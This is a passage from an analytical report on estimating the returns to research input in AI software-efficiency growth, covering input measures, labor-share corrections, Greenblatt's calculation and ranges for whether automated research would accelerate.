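| Yearly changes observed | Correlation between log A and log I | Effective sample size | Smallest lambda that passes |
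|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.02 | 1.6 |

With five years of data, even a perfect input measure would usually fail the test unless lambda were above 1, which is unrealistic. Ten years could be enough, but only if growth were uneven and the same law held throughout. For AI companies, a failed test is therefore very weak evidence against the input measure.

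Companies could run a much better test on their own records by counting experiments each week, as Fishtest does, and comparing the counts with the efficiency gains that followed. Frequent data would help only if the number of experiments varied. Randomly assigning staff and compute to teams would create that variation and also prevent the bias that arises when teams with promising ideas get more resources.

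### Checks that remain possible

Outsiders can compare companies over the same period, which removes any trend that all the companies share. If research input matters, a company that expands its research faster should usually improve faster. Comparing companies can change the conclusion. Using 45 years of data on US firms, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) find in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that the response of patents to research input has been flat or rising across firms, even though national figures suggest that research is becoming less productive.

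For AI, the expected differences in efficiency growth are small compared with the errors in measuring it. Suppose two companies have equally efficient software, but one has twice the research input. With a lambda of 0.4, if the smaller company's efficiency triples in a year, the larger company's should rise 4.3-fold. Published estimates of industry-wide growth differ by more than the gap between these two figures. Companies also use one another's discoveries, which narrows the gap in efficiency without making research less useful.

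An analyst can use a sudden change in staff or compute in the same way as the fluctuations in Stockfish testing. If a new data center doubled a company's research input overnight, the same lambda of 0.4 would raise its efficiency growth from threefold to at most 4.3-fold a year. Its software would be only about 9 percent more efficient after three months than it would have been otherwise, and up to 42 percent more efficient after a year. The analyst would probably need to wait a year to see the effect, and by then other things would have changed.

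A change in input is useful evidence when its cause has little to do with how promising the company's ideas are, as with a late chip delivery. A hiring spree that follows a breakthrough isn't useful evidence, because progress might have sped up without the new hires. Research staff and compute often grow together, so their effects are easiest to separate when only one of them changes.

Comparing independent measures of the same research can reveal errors in them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a growth rate of 0.85 a year for OpenAI's staff and one of about 0.88 for staff across AI companies. The two rates are close, but OpenAI's employees are probably included in both. Both also cover all staff, so if the share who do research fell, both would overstate the growth in research staff. Agreement between a headcount, deflated research spending and the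 number of names on model reports would be stronger evidence that the measures track research, especially if growth in all three sped up and slowed down in the same years. It would not show that research drives progress.

The most demanding check is to predict later progress. The analyst chooses lambda, beta and the input series using data up to a certain date, then publishes one forecast from that model and another from a model that omits research input. Fixing the choices in advance prevents the analyst from picking whichever series happens to fit the later data.

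The two forecasts differ only if input growth changes. In a field where input has doubled and efficiency has tripled every year, both models predict a ninefold gain over the next two years if input keeps doubling. If input stops growing, the model without input still predicts a ninefold gain, while a model with a lambda of 1 and an r of 1.58 predicts about a fourfold gain. The gap would keep widening while input stayed flat, so a long slowdown in hiring or chip supply would be the best opportunity to test an input measure.

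## How the choice of input changes the estimated returns

Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. If software efficiency triples every year, r is above 1 for any input that grows less than threefold a year and below 1 for any input that grows faster. The estimate of r is therefore above 1 when the input is OpenAI's staff and below 1 when it is the company's spending on compute.

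### One output, four inputs

Ho and Whitfill use a growth rate of 1.1 for software efficiency. The table keeps that figure fixed and changes only the input.

| Input | Growth rate | r | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff | 0.85 | 1.29 | Extra compute adds nothing to research, and the share of staff who do research is constant |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 1.30 | 0.85 | Extra staff add nothing, compute prices are constant, and research gets a constant share of compute |
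| Index of staff and compute | 1.15 | 0.96 | Shares of spending, with 0.67 for compute, reflect what each input contributes |
| Papers on language models | 0.58 | 1.9 | Published papers are a constant share of all research, and each represents the same amount of work |

The first three values of r are simple ratios, and the last is the central value of a statistical estimate. The growth rate for the last one is calculated from its r.

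Whatever the weights, the index gives an estimate of r between those from staff and compute alone. The estimate from the paper count lies outside that range, so reweighting OpenAI's inputs can't make the two estimates agree. Papers grew more slowly than either input at OpenAI, partly because they come mostly from universities and perhaps also because companies publish a shrinking share of their work. The index puts r too low if academic research contributes much to frontier models, while the paper count puts it too high if secrecy explains the gap.

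These differences in r matter for forecasts. Suppose AI systems do all the research, labor is the only input and lambda is 1. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. With an r of 0.96, each doubling takes 3 percent longer, which is close to exponential growth, and with an r of 1.9, each takes 28 percent less time.

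### What changes when compute stays fixed

The threshold of r = 1 applies if research needs only thinking, so that research input grows in proportion to software efficiency. If research also needs experiments, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles only one of the inputs.

If experiment compute (K) is fixed and labor (L) is proportional to A, the Cobb-Douglas function K^a × L^(1−a) makes research input proportional to A^(1−a), where a is compute's weight. Substituting this into the Jones law of motion makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(lambda × (1−a) − beta). Progress accelerates only if that exponent is positive, which requires:

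(1 − a) × r > 1

The estimate of r therefore has to be multiplied by labor's share before it is compared with 1. For OpenAI, this lowers r from 0.96 to 0.32. If lambda is 1, each doubling of efficiency would then take 64 percent longer than the last, rather than 3 percent longer.

Ho and Whitfill apply the same correction to their estimates from paper counts, lowering the range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Chan and colleagues calculate a tenfold acceleration from the uncorrected values. With fixed compute and a labor share of one-third, those values imply that progress slows down.

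Counting compute lowers the result twice. It first reduces the estimate of r from 1.29 to 0.96, because compute grew faster than staff. It then reduces the part of r that applies to automated research by two-thirds. Counting compute in only one step is a mistake. For example, multiplying the staff-only estimate by labor's share gives 0.43, but the staff-only method attributes to labor alone the progress that the extra compute helped produce.

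The weight on compute has very different effects on the two results.

| Compute's weight | r | r times labor's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

Raising the compute weight from 0.40 to 0.75 lowers r by 13 percent but lowers the corrected value by almost two-thirds. A rough weight is therefore good enough to describe past research, but not to forecast the effects of automation. With these growth rates, acceleration would require a compute weight below 0.16, and no interpretation of OpenAI's budget gives a weight that low.

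Under Cobb-Douglas, labor's share also stays the same however abundant labor becomes. If compute and labor are complements, the share falls. Forethought illustrates the bottleneck argument with a rho of −0.2. At that value, a labor share of 0.33 falls to 0.24 after labor has grown tenfold and to 0.11 after it has grown 1,000-fold, and the corrected r falls from 0.32 to 0.23 and then to 0.11.

If labor and compute are substitutes, labor's share rises as labor increases. With Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of the elasticity of substitution, 2.58, the share reaches 0.67 after a tenfold increase in labor. The estimate of r from language-model papers would then have a corrected value of 1.27, which is high enough for acceleration. The corrected value for the index would still be below 1, because its uncorrected r is only 0.96 and labor's share cannot exceed 1. Easy substitution can therefore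 produce acceleration only if the uncorrected r is above 1.

The unit used to measure compute can reverse the result. Suppose the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, and that number has not changed because final training runs grew as fast as experiment compute. Under Cobb-Douglas, the input index then grows at a rate of only 0.28, and r is 3.9. Multiplying r by labor's share gives 1.29, the staff-only value, because all of the index's growth comes from staff.

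However, the need to scale experiments with frontier training runs is also the main reason to doubt Cobb-Douglas. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data available that software alone could not drive an intelligence explosion if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to training runs. If research needs people and experiments in fixed proportions, extra AI labor adds nothing, and the corrected value is zero rather than 1.29.

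### Ryan Greenblatt's calculation

In early 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a rough estimate of whether automated research would accelerate with a fixed supply of chips. His inputs were partly data and partly guesses:

- Staff working on the capabilities of language models had roughly tripled each year, but their average quality had fallen, so he counted this as a doubling.
- Twice as many people do not finish the same work twice as fast. He raised the doubling to the power 0.7, which gives 1.6, as if the same employees worked 1.6 times as fast each year.
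- Compute had quadrupled each year.
- Compute's weight was 0.4. He guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly, and the base-10 logarithm of 2.5 is 0.4.
- Software efficiency had grown 3-fold to 4-fold a year, and he used 3.5.

Greenblatt first calculated that the inputs together had grown 2.3-fold a year and divided 3.5 by 2.3 to get 1.52. He treated this as a constant multiplier on the effect of labor. Doubling labor alone would then multiply software efficiency by 1.52 × 2^0.6, or 2.3. Since this was more than a doubling, progress would accelerate.

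A reader replied that the multiplier depends on the length of the period. Over half a year, efficiency grows 1.87-fold and inputs 1.52-fold, so the multiplier is only 1.23. Doubling labor would then raise efficiency 1.87-fold, which is less than a doubling, so the same data would imply that progress slows. A ratio of growth rates doesn't depend on the length of the period, because halving the period halves both rates. Greenblatt accepted the correction.

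At these growth rates, research input grows at 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6, or 0.84 a year. The table gives r before and after multiplying by labor's share of 0.6.

| Yearly growth of efficiency | r | r times labor's share |
|---|---|---|
| ×3 | 1.31 | 0.79 |
| ×3.5 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| ×4 | 1.66 | 0.99 |

All three values of r are above 1 before the correction and below 1 after it. The result is sensitive to the guess about compute. If researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 3 times more slowly instead of 2.5 times, the corrected value for 3.5-fold growth falls from 0.90 to 0.72. With the weight of 0.67 from OpenAI's budget, it falls to 0.38.

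Greenblatt then changed another assumption. A given improvement in training efficiency can make AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper to run, so doubling software efficiency may more than double their useful work. If AI labor is proportional to A^c, the condition for acceleration becomes:

c × (1 − a) × r > 1

Greenblatt originally set c at about 1.1. He raised it to about 2 after Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated about 2 from small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. The change doubles the corrected result from 0.90 to 1.80.

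The evidence for the value of c is weak. Ho and Whitfill point out that c is exactly 1 if software efficiency means inference efficiency. If it means training efficiency, c is 1 only if the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to training compute. They find little data on whether making researchers twice as smart is as useful as having twice as many of them. For their own index, c would have to be above 3.2 to bring the corrected value above 1.

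### Penalizing parallel work twice

Applying Greenblatt's second adjustment to labor, from a doubling to a factor of 1.6, can count the same effects twice in the Jones law, because lambda already accounts for duplicated effort and for work that people can't do in parallel. The adjustment makes research input grow more slowly and so raises the estimate of r. The next table uses 3.5-fold efficiency growth and a compute weight of 0.4.

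| Measure of labor | Yearly growth | r | r times labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | ×3 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| Adjusted for falling quality | ×2 | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| Adjusted for quality and parallel work | ×1.6 | 1.50 | 0.90 |

The series should be adjusted for quality if average quality fell, and for parallel work only if the forecast treats AI labor in the same way. An r of 1.50 describes what happens when researchers work faster, so 0.90 is the right result if better software makes every AI researcher proportionally faster. If better software instead lets a company run twice as many AI researchers at the same speed, they count as only 1.6 times the labor, so the result has to be multiplied by 0.7, which gives 0.63. Using 0.90 in that case would discount parallel work by human researchers but not by the AI systems that replace them.

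The opposite error is to use the reduced series in a law of motion whose lambda is also 0.7, which applies the penalty twice. If labor were the only input, doubling the number of researchers would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.4 instead of the 1.6 implied by the assumed penalty.

### The calibration with r = 1

Cunningham and colleagues assume that labor, compute and efficiency all triple every year, so the estimated returns, r, are 1 however labor and compute are weighted. If labor instead doubles each year, r rises to 1.58 when labor is the only input, but to 1.14 when the input index gives compute a weight of 0.67.

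The table shows several changes to the calibration, using that weight where compute and staff grow at different rates. The last column shows how much one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research effort for progress to sustain its own acceleration, which is 1/(6.5 × r). The 6.5 comes from how index scores rise with training compute, and it implies that tripling efficiency adds about seven points.

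| Change | Growth rate of input | r | Required rise in research effort per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Compute grows 3.3-fold | 1.16 | 0.95 | 16% |
| Staff only double | 0.96 | 1.14 | 14% |
| Research inference compute grows 30-fold, with an average share of 10 percent | 1.33 | 0.83 | 19% |
| Staff only double, and research inference compute grows as above | 1.21 | 0.91 | 17% |

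The 30-fold growth and the 10 percent share are hypothetical, since companies publish neither. If the share were 1 percent, the same growth would lower r from 1.00 to 0.98. AI work therefore affects the index much less while companies spend little on it, even if it grows quickly.

One reason Cunningham and colleagues give for leaving out AI work is that their efficiency estimate dates from 2024, before coding agents did much research. This is a good reason, because adding the AI work of 2026 to the input without updating efficiency growth would compare a recent input with an older output. If AI work grew as in the fourth row and efficiency grew fourfold in the same year, r would be 1.04 instead of 0.83.

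Uncertainty about efficiency growth can move r further than any of these changes. The same paper cites estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. If inputs triple each year, those rates give an r of 0.37 and 0.83, respectively.

This calibration doesn't need a separate labor-share correction, because its second elasticity already measures how much AI capability raises total research effort. But the evidence for that elasticity does need the correction. A fourfold gain in the output of Anthropic's staff over 16 index points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues note that gains in total research are usually smaller than gains on human tasks. If labor supplies a third of research input and compute doesn't grow, a fourfold gain in labor raises research effort by only about 3 percent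 per point, a fifth of what their condition requires.

### Which way each error pushes r

Overstating the growth of research input makes the estimate of r too low, and understating it makes the estimate too high. The following rules apply this to the measures used for AI companies.

| Choice | Effect on r |
|---|---|
| Leaving out outside researchers whose useful work grows more slowly | Too low |
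| Counting all staff while the share who do research falls | Too low |
| Counting staff equally while their average quality falls | Too low |
| Treating a general rise in pay as a rise in quality | Too low |
| Using total compute while the share for research falls | Too low |
| Setting the starting stock too small | Too low |
| Using compute spending while the price of compute falls | Too high |
| Counting papers while companies publish a smaller share of their work | Too high |
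| Leaving out AI work while it grows faster than other inputs | Too high |
| Reducing labor for parallel work when lambda already does so | Too high |

In a combined index, the effect of an error in one input also depends on that input's weight. With a compute weight of 0.67, overstating the growth rate of OpenAI's staff by 0.1 lowers r by about 3 percent, while the same error in compute lowers it by about 6 percent. Errors can also offset each other. OpenAI's compute spending excludes the effect of falling prices, which raises r, but includes chips that serve users, which lowers r if their share of spending is growing.

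### Reporting a range

An analyst can turn these rules into a range with the following procedure:

1. State whether r is meant to describe past research or to forecast automated research with fixed compute.
2. Choose one estimate of efficiency growth and use the same years for the inputs.
3. Calculate r from the cost-share index, and report the staff-only and compute-only values beside it.
4. Change the boundary, unit, weights, starting stock and treatment of AI work one at a time, with the reason for each alternative.
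5. Combine the changes into a range.
6. For a forecast, multiply each result by labor's share, using the same weight as in the index. Show the effect of c separately.
7. Repeat the calculation with a different estimate of efficiency growth.

The table applies this to OpenAI, using efficiency growth of 1.1. The case of outside researchers, the falling research share, and the gain from AI help are hypothetical.

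| Choice | Alternative | r | r times labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Index with a compute weight of 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Boundary | Outsiders supply 20 percent of research input, and their work grows by 20 percent a year | 1.15 | 0.38 |
| Boundary | Research staff only, as their share of all staff falls from 60 to 40 percent over three years | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Unit | Compute in H100 equivalents, growing at 1.41 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
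| Unit | R&D compute only, growing at 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.35 |
| Weights | Compute's weight is 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| Weights | Compute's weight is 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Starting stock | A third of the steady-growth value, over three years | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Starting stock | Three times the steady-growth value, over three years | 1.37 | 0.45 |
| AI work | AI help doubles output per person in 18 months | 0.84 | 0.28 |

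A change to the boundary, the unit of compute, the weights or the starting stock can by itself move r across 1. Small changes are enough because the baseline is just below 1. r would cross 1 if outsiders supplied just over 5 percent of research input, or if the starting stock were 17 percent larger. Counting AI work only lowers r, so it can't move this baseline across 1, but it could bring an estimate that starts above 1 below it.

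Combining all the high alternatives gives an r of about 2.1, and combining all the low ones gives 0.6, but the choices are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a more reasonable range for r is about 0.7 to 1.5. The upper end comes from taking the logarithm of each alternative's ratio to the baseline, then taking the square root of the sum of the squares of the largest upward change for each choice. The lower end uses the largest downward changes in the same way. Most of the range's width comes from the starting stock.

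For automated research with fixed compute, the same method gives a range of about 0.2 to 0.7, and the weight on compute becomes the largest source of upward uncertainty. No single alternative in the table raises the corrected value above 1. If c were 2, the range would double to 0.4–1.4, and it would again be uncertain whether progress accelerates.

All of these ranges assume that efficiency triples every year. If it grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate for the whole stack, the range for r becomes 1.5 to 3.1, entirely above 1, and the corrected range with a c of 1 becomes 0.4 to 1.5.
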